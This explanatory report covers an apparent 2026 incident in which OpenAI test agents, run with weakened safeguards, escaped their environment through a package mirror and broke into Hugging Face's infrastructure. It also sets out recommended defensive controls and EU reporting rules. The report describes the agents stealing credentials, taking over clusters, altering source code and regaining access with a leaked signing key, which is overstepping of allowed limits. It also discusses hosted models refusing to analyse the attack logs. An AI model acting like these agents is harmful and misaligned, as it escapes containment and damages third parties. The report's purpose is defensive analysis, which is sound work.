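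The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday, almost 45 hours after the first command on a worker. Hugging Face's staff had by then cut the agents' network access. An analyst who noticed the attack on Sunday morning would have been too late to contain it within the dataset service.

### Reconstructing the attack

The agents had worked from a computer outside Hugging Face, which ran an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer and matched them with its own records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, gives the total as 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups.

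The usual figure of about 17,600 actions covers the whole recovered campaign, which Dubach notes lasted about four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* wrongly attributes all 17,600 actions to those two and a half days. More than a quarter of them, 4,914 in the daily totals that noze lists, date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into a worker. The figure includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the agents may have done more.

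The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face identified after working out how they had done it. If Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it would have left most of those secrets off its list of credentials to replace.

Some of the evidence was misleading. Lee writes that the logs contained the agents' long notes to themselves, and that pieces of code from the test were indistinguishable from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive, but it meant the company didn't have to prove that every suspicious file was harmless.

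Hugging Face used language models to decode the data, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from false leads. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Models can misread logs, so it matters that the company could check the results against records from its own systems.

### Finding the connection with OpenAI

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack. It thought the attacker might have got around the safeguards of a hosted model or used an open-weight one. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

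An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package mirror. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

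This attribution is much firmer than those for the GTG-1002 or marimo attacks. The two investigations had independently found the same credentials and account, and the company responsible admitted its part. But the connection came a week after the attack ended, and it depended on OpenAI noticing a later attack by its agents on its own network. OpenAI's staff had also investigated suspicious activity from the same test in late June and advised that there was no need to stop it.

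The victim of a criminal group could not expect this kind of help. Hugging Face had records of thousands of the agents' actions and still could not identify the model the agents ran on.

### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted frontier models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious programs. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

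The argument against such refusals is that they hindered the victim but not the attacker. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the agents could work on exploits while Hugging Face's staff could not get help understanding them. Delay is risky when investigators do not yet know which stolen credentials still work. The research firm Forrester adds that companies increasingly depend on safety limits that others operate and can change. The refusals also withheld little help from criminals, who can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

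There is a good case for them too. A provider usually sees only the request, and a thief who wants to understand somebody else's exploit can send the same logs as an investigator and claim to be responding to an attack. Such logs contain working credentials and may describe flaws that other companies have not yet fixed. In this case, JFrog did not release its fixes for Artifactory until 27 July.

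The intrusion is also evidence for safeguards. OpenAI tested its production systems afterwards and found that they would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. OpenAI ran these tests itself, knowing what to look for, but they suggest that the type of block that hindered the investigators might have stopped the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards.

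Refusing such requests from unknown users seems defensible, but the lack of a quick way to make an exception for a company that can prove it is under attack is much harder to defend. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models, but only after the intrusion. Approval in advance would suit a large platform, but Larkfield would probably not think to apply until it was too late. It would also struggle to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 on rented machines that an attacker might already control.

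### A new capability or familiar methods at greater speed

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the arrival of groups of attacking agents as "a dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability". It calls the incident the first known case of such a group attacking without authorisation. The agents shared tools and stolen credentials, and one could continue where another had stopped. OpenAI argues that companies should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Lee's post-mortem similarly calls the incident the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack, although he advises readers to discount his enthusiasm because he helped write it.

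The SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques as mundane, since any defender would recognise a combination of exposed credentials and unknown flaws, and says only the autonomy was new. It notes that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so the test measured the models' maximum ability rather than their normal behaviour. It recommends treating OpenAI's framing as marketing until someone independent confirms it, because a story about a model escaping is also publicity for the model.

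Other security companies agree that the methods were not new. Akamai lists seven steps in the attack and argues that none would have surprised anyone in a security test in 2015. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* argues that the speed and scale of the techniques nevertheless change the economics of attacks.

OpenAI and the diary disagree less than their wording suggests. OpenAI accepts that the agents did not fundamentally change how attackers break into computers and that basic defences still matter, while the diary accepts that an agent completing every step of an attack without supervision is new. They differ mainly on how much that changes for defenders.

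Part of the diary's scepticism is now out of date. The diary was published while OpenAI was still investigating, and Hugging Face's timeline and the files in the public repositories have since confirmed much of what happened. The diary also cites results in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI later reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which means the other 700 had each been solved at least once. The two figures measure different things, but OpenAI's is more relevant to an attacker who can run many agents and needs only one to succeed.

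Calling the methods familiar also understates the attack's difficulty. The types of flaw were old, but the agents had to find unreported examples in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's dataset service. OpenAI overstates what the incident shows when it presents it as proof that models can find such flaws without seeing a system's source code, because the agents could read the worker's source code before they ran code on a worker.

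On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took a little over five recorded actions a minute. A person with a few scripts could easily send commands at that rate, but would find it much harder to read each result, choose a sensible next step and keep going through the night while colleagues pursued several other routes. Hugging Face wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

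An experiment has escaped and attacked outsiders before. Schneier, a security specialist, compares the incident with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. Intent would probably be much harder to prove in OpenAI's case, because Morris released his program on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

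OpenAI also predicted that criminals would soon use groups of agents deliberately. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reported that attackers were using Artex and similar tools for intrusions at machine speed. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which several agents each worked on a different layer of a company's defences. Unit 42, which investigates attacks for the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates that the work would have taken human teams about two weeks.

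The attacker Unit 42 described was a person who used agents. Part of the evidence that this person used frontier models is what they claimed during ransom negotiations, and an extortionist has reason to exaggerate. These cases support OpenAI's prediction that criminals would adopt agents, but they do not yet show criminals using a group of agents as large or as independent as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

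The diary correctly describes the methods as familiar, and OpenAI is right that defenders have less room for error. Hugging Face's connector had excessive rights before July. A human intruder might have missed it or taken weeks to find it, but the agents found it within hours of getting in.

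## After July 2026: security practices for organisations that host models

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) lists five Hugging Face controls that held in July, based on Hugging Face's timeline. The cloud provider's permissions blocked every request to change cloud resources, although the agents had sent these only as trial runs. Another 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys failed. The agents could not connect to the hub's main database, and a policy kept them from tampering with the build process. A list of permitted web addresses stopped datasets from fetching the workers' cloud credentials.

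These controls worked even though nobody had noticed the attack. The agents still got past the last one by having a worker read its own files, which the list of addresses did not cover. An attacker who can fail thousands of times and keep trying will often find such a gap, so a platform needs several controls that do not share a weakness.

Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, and most of the other companies that have published advice since July also sell security products. Their advice is based largely on one incident. Nobody has published a comparison of break-ins at platforms with and without these practices, so the order below is a matter of judgement. It favours controls that would have stopped the July attack early, whatever flaw the agents had used.

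### Disposable virtual machines for uploads

When someone uploads a dataset, the platform can start a small virtual machine to process that upload alone, then delete the machine when the job is done. A separate program, which never opens the files, gives the virtual machine a copy of them and stores the output, so the virtual machine needs no passwords or internet access.

In July the agents began by making a worker return its own settings, which included passwords and tokens. On a machine like this, they would have found nothing useful. The template flaw would still have let them run commands, but only on a machine that held no credentials and would last only a few more minutes. This practice limits the damage even from flaws the platform doesn't know about, which is the main reason to put it first.

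The extra computing time is manageable. If a hub processed 100,000 uploads a day and each virtual machine took two seconds to start, startup would add about 56 machine-hours a day. Memory is a bigger burden, because every job needs its own operating system. Engineers would also have to rewrite jobs that connect directly to internal systems. Hugging Face's workers, for instance, held a database password that never expired, and the agents used it.

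After the intrusion, OpenAI adopted virtual machines for the research systems where its agents run code. Hugging Face announced narrower changes to its workers. It closed the two flaws and extended its use of workload identity, in which the platform confirms which program is requesting access and issues it a temporary credential. This replaces stored passwords, but an attacker who controls a worker can still use its identity.

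Virtual machines need limits on their network access to contain an agent. According to OpenAI, an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine around its test environment on 9 July. Network rules blocked its attempt to reach the internet directly, so it went through the package mirror, which it was allowed to use. These limits can also weaken if engineers give the machines a little more access each time a job fails.

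### Formats and settings that cannot run code

A hub can require formats that hold only data, such as Parquet for tables and safetensors for weights, and treat everything in a settings file as plain text. These measures would have closed both flaws the agents used to get into the workers.

Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, suggests two tests. If someone writes a small sum as a template in a settings field, the software should return the text as typed, not the answer. If a data file refers to a system folder on the worker, the software should refuse to open it. A later update could easily bring the weakness back, so a platform can run both tests automatically whenever it changes its loading software.

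Most of the burden falls on users, because HDF5 is common in science and some researchers deliberately spread one dataset over several files. A hub could convert these files for users, but it would have to open them, which it should do on a disposable machine.

A file format that contains no code can still be dangerous if the program that reads it has a flaw. In July one agent used a malformed HDF5 file to obtain part of a worker's memory without running any commands. Safer formats therefore come second, although they would have stopped the main attack earlier than a virtual machine would have.

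### Blocking the cloud identity service

Containers can often reach the service that gives a cloud machine its temporary credentials, as they could at Hugging Face in both 2024 and 2026. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* explains that on Amazon's Kubernetes service, these credentials by default let an attacker download every container image and list the computing resources in the account.

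An administrator can block the service's address for all ordinary containers. On Amazon's cloud, they can also limit replies to one network hop, so that replies reach programs running directly on the machine but normally not those inside a container. Either measure would have interrupted the attacker's move from a single worker to the cluster. Hugging Face now blocks the service for every container. Delinea considers this the single most valuable change, because an attacker who can run code in one container then can't easily obtain the machine's credentials and use them to enter the cluster. It also requires no new product.

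Blocking the instance metadata endpoint will break some jobs. HashiCorp's *How to Block Remote Worker Access to Instance Metadata Endpoint in Terraform* warns that any job that gets its credentials from the endpoint will need another source. The block can also miss containers that share the host's network connection. A team can check for this by starting a temporary container in each cluster and trying to reach the endpoint from it. Hugging Face's 2024 fix probably missed its dataset workers, so the check should include clusters that nobody thinks of as exposed.

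A related control limits which containers a cluster may start. Hugging Face had no rule against containers with full access to their host, and a storage program's account could create them anywhere in the cluster. The agents used that account to take over machines. Hugging Face says it has since tightened its rules. But some storage and monitoring software needs this access, and attackers will look for those exceptions.

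Blocking the identity service takes much less work than moving uploads to virtual machines. An organisation that has done neither should start with the block, even though it would probably prevent less.

### Separate, short-lived credentials

The agents found 136 keys in a single stored object. One key belonged to the connector that Hugging Face shared between clusters, and it gave the agents administrator rights on two clusters within a second. If each cluster had used its own credential, with only the rights it needed, the agents would have had to break into each cluster separately.

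Short-lived credentials also help, though less than one might expect. The agents obtained tokens that lasted 24 hours. With a 15-minute limit, an agent would have needed about 240 successive tokens to keep working for the roughly two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face. A program can easily request those while it still controls the machine. Short lifetimes help most after defenders have removed the attacker, because any copied tokens soon stop working.

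Signing keys need different treatment, since whoever holds one can make new tokens. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that encrypting stored keys would not have helped in July, because the cluster decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them. A key management service is safer because it signs tokens on request but never releases the key.

An attacker who takes over the program that requests signatures could still ask the signing service to sign anything. trackr.live therefore recommends placing a small program in front of that service to check whom each token is for, which service will accept it and how long it will last. Every new token then depends on two more systems, and a failure in either could stop people from logging in. That risk seems worth accepting to protect a key that attackers could use to impersonate other users.

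Hugging Face has shut down the shared connector and is rebuilding it. It also plans to flag tokens used from unexpected locations. According to Delinea, the agents connected outside machines to Hugging Face's private network 181 times, though noze had read that figure as the number of devices within reach. Checking the origin of each connection should have blocked many of them. But Hatagale notes that the agents later sent traffic out through Hugging Face's own network, where its origin would have looked normal.

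### User tokens that do less and expire sooner

Better token rules would have done little to stop the July intrusion, because the agents could have opened their own accounts instead of using leaked tokens. The rules matter more for protecting the hub's users, as Lasso's findings showed in 2023.

A hub can limit each token to particular repositories, make it read-only unless the user asks for more access, and have it expire by default. A token that expired after 30 days would probably be useless by the time someone found it in an old dataset. Hugging Face already offers tokens with narrow rights. A btw.media article on the 2024 Spaces leak distinguishes revoking tokens, which contains a leak, from narrowing their rights, which limits the harm from the next one.

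Token expiry can break automated jobs, and users who find this annoying may choose the longest period on offer. Scanning can also miss tokens that are not in their usual form. A hub could also require a second person to approve new weights for its most downloaded repositories, so that a thief would need access to two accounts.

### Egress control on a platform that must stay online

Egress control is harder for a hub than for a company like Larkfield, because a hub's workers have to contact the hub itself. In July the agents used that connection, as well as public sites for sharing text and capturing web requests. noze notes that these sites have good reputations, so a filter that blocks only suspicious addresses would have allowed traffic to them.

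The strictest useful arrangement lets a worker contact only one internal gateway. The gateway gives the worker the files for its current job and accepts a result of the expected type and size. It can't create a repository or read someone else's dataset. This arrangement would have blocked both access to the public sites and the channel through the hub. Its drawbacks are mainly that it takes engineering time to build and that datasets that fetch some of their contents from other websites would no longer work.

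OpenAI has limited its research systems to approved destinations and enforces this in two separate places, so that one mistake should not open a route. Any service that can reach the internet for a restricted machine is also part of that machine's egress control and needs the same care. According to OpenAI's records, staff took the compromised package mirror offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt one into service early the next day, with several known weaknesses blocked. Less than 47 hours later, agents had used a different flaw to reach the internet again through the rebuilt mirror.

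### Publishing systems apart from uploads

A hub also publishes software, such as the libraries people use to download models. If an intruder can get from a dataset worker to the machines that build those libraries, a break-in at the hub can become a supply-chain attack on its users.

The agents came fairly close to this. They altered a private source repository and started an automated build, but none of their code reached a release. They got that far partly because the stolen key to the private network belonged to an automated build system, and machines using that key could reach the internal build network.

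To prevent this, a hub can put its build machines, source code permissions and publishing tokens in a separate cloud account that no upload worker can reach. A proposed change should run only on a machine without secrets. After a second person approves the change, another machine can build the release and publish it.

The separation slows releases and gives the company more systems to maintain. It is also easy to undo by accident, for example if both sides accept the same administrator account. This practice ranks below the previous ones because it does not protect private datasets or customers' tokens. It matters more than its rank suggests at a hub with very widely used libraries, because a bad release could reach millions of machines.

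### A responder at any hour

After its monitoring failed to page anyone during the attack, Hugging Face arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI goes further by expecting the people it pages to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack. The monitoring also uses the models' written reasoning, which only the organisation running a model can read, so Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions.

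Keeping one person available at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A small platform will probably have to share an on-call service with other companies. The people on call need authority to disconnect a system, because paging them achieves very little if they must wait for a manager's approval.

The alerts also have to be useful enough that staff keep reading them. trackr.live says every container in a Kubernetes cluster regularly renews its tokens, and predicts that if each renewal triggered an alert, staff would mute the alerts within a day. A more useful alert flags a machine that requests a token for a program it is not running. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, administrators must first switch on the logs that record these requests and pay to store them.

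Elastic, which sells monitoring software, has matched its detection rules to the stages of the July attack but does not claim complete coverage. Paging comes last in this order because it helps only after something has gone wrong. It is still essential, because a platform that relies on prevention alone has no way to respond to an intruder who finds a new way in.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI changed

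"Adopted" in the table means the company says it has made the change. "Recommended" means security specialists advise it but the company has not announced it. OpenAI's column covers its research systems, which, like a hub, run code nobody has reviewed.

| Stage of the July intrusion | Control that would interrupt it | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents find leaked user tokens | Scanning, narrow rights and expiry | Scanning and narrow tokens existed before; default expiry recommended | Does not apply |
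| Uploaded settings make a worker read files or run commands | Formats and settings that cannot run code | Adopted for the two known flaws | Does not apply |
| The worker reveals its secrets | Disposable virtual machines without secrets | Recommended; workload identity extended | Virtual machines adopted |
| A container obtains its machine's credentials | Block on the cloud identity service | Adopted | Recommended |
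| A container takes over its host | Rules against containers with full host access | Adopted | Virtual machines adopted |
| One credential opens several clusters | Separate, short-lived credentials | Shared connector shut down, replacement under way | Shared mirror credential removed from new jobs |
| A stolen key signs new tokens | Signing service that keeps the key | Key replaced; signing service recommended | Recommended |
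| Outside machines join the private network | Checks on where a credential is used | Announced | Does not apply |
| Workers exchange commands and data with public sites | Egress control | Recommended | Adopted |
| Agents alter source code and start a build | Separate publishing systems | Recommended; existing build rules held | Does not apply |
| Alerts wait over a weekend | Paging at any hour | Adopted | Adopted |

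Hugging Face described its changes in July, and OpenAI described its own in August. OpenAI had finished only some of them by then. Its virtual machines were in place, for example, but it was still developing a tool to stop a test across the whole company.

Neither list came with results from an outside test. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and help identify improvements, which is useful but does not measure how well the new controls work. In July, noze said that nobody independent had confirmed Hugging Face's account.

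To get better evidence, Hatagale proposes that a company replay the attack on a copy of its own systems and record which action first sets off an alarm. This is possible because Hugging Face published so much detail. An alarm at action 400 is better than one at action 11,000, but the company should also check how often the same alarm goes off during ordinary work. The replay would measure detection of this attack only, and a different attacker might avoid the actions that triggered the alarm.

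### A forensic model tested in advance

After hosted models refused to examine its attack logs, Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. A useful test would be to give the model records from an old incident and compare its findings with what people already know about that incident. The comparison would also show how often the model invents evidence, which is a particular danger when logs contain an agent's own mistaken notes.

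The model needs hardware that the attacker cannot reach. Keeping powerful processors idle is expensive, so a hub could instead reserve machines in a separate cloud account and practise starting the model there. Larkfield would do better to choose an incident response company in advance and ask which model it uses. An arrangement for exceptions to a hosted model's safeguards is also worth having, but SANS argues that it cannot replace a model that is already working.

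### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but gives no access. Legitimate programs have no reason to use one, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intruder. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems. In a post for SANS, Lee recommends using them widely, arguing that agents cannot easily tell them from real credentials.

If Hugging Face had added ten decoys to the 136 keys that the agents found, an agent that tried 20 of the 146 at random would have had about a 78% chance of using at least one decoy. In practice, an agent would have picked keys with promising names, so the decoys would have needed promising names too.

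Decoys cost little, but a company's own scanners may set them off, and employees who do not know about them may waste time trying to fix them. They are also useless if nobody reads their alerts at weekends.

There is very little public evidence of how well decoy credentials work against agents. An agent could learn to test credentials more cautiously, or to ignore any that seem too convenient. Even so, the attacker has to avoid every decoy, because using just one can reveal the attack.

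### Practising a mass replacement of credentials

After the attack, Hugging Face replaced credentials throughout its infrastructure, even on clusters that the agents had never entered. Delinea explains that this was necessary because many credentials were long-lived and shared by several systems, so Hugging Face could not prove which ones were safe. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement among the responses that worked.

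To replace credentials quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of them that shows who is responsible for each one and which programs depend on it. It should practise by replacing a few real credentials every few months. This will probably break something, but it is better to discover a forgotten dependency during an exercise than during an attack.

The company should cut off the intruder's access before it replaces any credentials, because an intruder who can still read where they are stored can steal the new ones as easily as the old. It should then replace its signing keys, and after that the tokens those keys produce.

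Trackr.live explains that replacing a stolen signing key does not immediately end its use, because other services may keep a copy of the information they use to check signatures. If a company withdraws a key at noon and one of its services updates that copy every six hours, a thief could go on making tokens that the service accepts until 6 p.m. Tokens that expire after 15 minutes would not help, since the thief could make new ones. The company needs a way to force every service to update immediately.

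OpenAI's experience shows how a missed key can undo other repairs. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material from the earlier attack in a part of the package mirror that anyone could read. It included an encrypted signing key and the means to decrypt it. The mirror still accepted tokens made with that key, so the agents regained administrator access without breaking in again.

### Notices about removed files

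Removing a malicious file from a hub does not protect people who have already downloaded it. An anonymous blogger, theguptalog (2026), claims to have reported a dataset that contained a hidden backdoor and had been downloaded 2,400 times. By this account, Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours but said it had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it. Nobody else has confirmed the story, so it is weak evidence about Hugging Face's practice. The problem it describes would exist on any hub that allows downloads without an account.

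When a hub removes a file, it can email users who were logged in when they downloaded it. For everyone else, it could leave a notice at the file's old address with the reason for the removal and the file's checksum. It could also publish a list of withdrawn files' checksums for download programs to consult. Larkfield could then check the list every night and learn that a model had been withdrawn, even if its engineer never revisited the page.

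To email users, a hub must record who downloaded what, which some users will reasonably dislike. The hub could keep these records for a limited time, such as 90 days. A false alarm on a public list could damage an honest uploader's reputation. The list should distinguish confirmed malware from files that a hub removed for copyright or other reasons.

### What customers can do

A customer cannot inspect how a hub protects its workers, but it can rely on them less. Larkfield could start by keeping its own approved copy of each model. The engineer would download one exact version of the repository, rather than whichever is newest, and record each file's checksum. After checking the files and testing the model, the engineer would put the copy in internal storage that the production server can read but not change.

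If an intruder later altered the model on Hugging Face, or the hub went down, Larkfield's copy would not be affected. However, the copy would not receive corrections, and it would remain in use even if Hugging Face withdrew the original as malicious. Somebody has to check for corrections and withdrawals, perhaps once a week. If the original was already malicious when Larkfield downloaded it, the approved copy is malicious too.

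Larkfield should also load the model where there are no secrets to steal, such as in a container with no tokens and no internet access. A separate small program would fetch each claim, pass the text to the model and save the summary. If the model's files or packages contained malicious code, that code could read the claims passing through the container but could not open the claims database or send anything to an outside address.

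This takes more work than putting everything in one container, and the small program becomes a sensitive system. It must treat the summary as ordinary text, because otherwise it might follow commands in a malicious model's answers. For a company with confidential records, the separation is probably more useful than any file scanner, since it limits the harm from attacks that the scanner misses.

Finally, customers can limit the permissions of their Hugging Face tokens and practise replacing the tokens. In July, Hugging Face asked its users to replace their tokens, which a customer can do with confidence only if it knows where they are.

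### Guidance that companies may follow

Much of this advice predates the July 2026 intrusion. The American standards body NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024. It tells developers to give people and programs only the access they need to a model's weights, and to check that nobody has altered the weights. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA and agencies from allied countries. It advises organisations to examine an imported model in a separate environment before using it, much as Larkfield would with its approved copy.

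Neither document is legally binding on private companies, including those that run model hubs, although a customer can require NIST's practices by contract. American federal agencies must follow NIST's general security standards, and CISA can issue binding orders to civilian agencies.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the theft of weights. Its recommendations define five security levels according to the attacker that a developer should be able to withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

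RAND's security levels only partly fit a hub. Some of RAND's measures, such as reducing the number of copies and of people with access, would help keep customers' private models secret. Users of a public model, which needs no protection against copying, need assurance that nobody has changed it, and a security level based on preventing theft does not measure that.

Cheap agents also make RAND's levels harder to apply. RAND describes a level 2 attacker roughly as one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a protected network at a median cost of $168. This suggests that a budget that indicated a minor attacker in 2024 may now pay for a much more serious attack. However, the simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not place the model at any particular level.

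### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and its reporting duties were set to begin on 11 September 2026, two months after the intrusion. They apply to manufacturers that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. The Act's requirements for secure design follow on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of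 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It is less clear how the Act would treat an intrusion like the one in July. An incident can count as severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product, and the agents had altered source code and started a build. But the Act covers products, and includes a website or hosting service only if a product needs that service to work. Hugging Face's free libraries may also fall outside the Act, which exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A hub with paying customers should not assume that this exemption covers everything it publishes.

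Artifactory is more obviously a product, because JFrog sells it. But the duty to report an exploited flaw depends on evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory on OpenAI's own systems, during OpenAI's own test. Legislators probably did not have such a case in mind.

Hosting services are more likely to fall under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud computing. Member states had to put it into national law by 17 October 2024, though several were late. The directive also requires organisations to give a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A hub that rents out computing power probably has to comply, but the details depend on where it is established.

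The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to most financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. If Larkfield were an insurer in the EU, the Act would require it to report major computer incidents and keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The register would include the company that rents graphics processors to Larkfield, but not necessarily Hugging Face, because an engineer can download a free model without anyone signing a contract.
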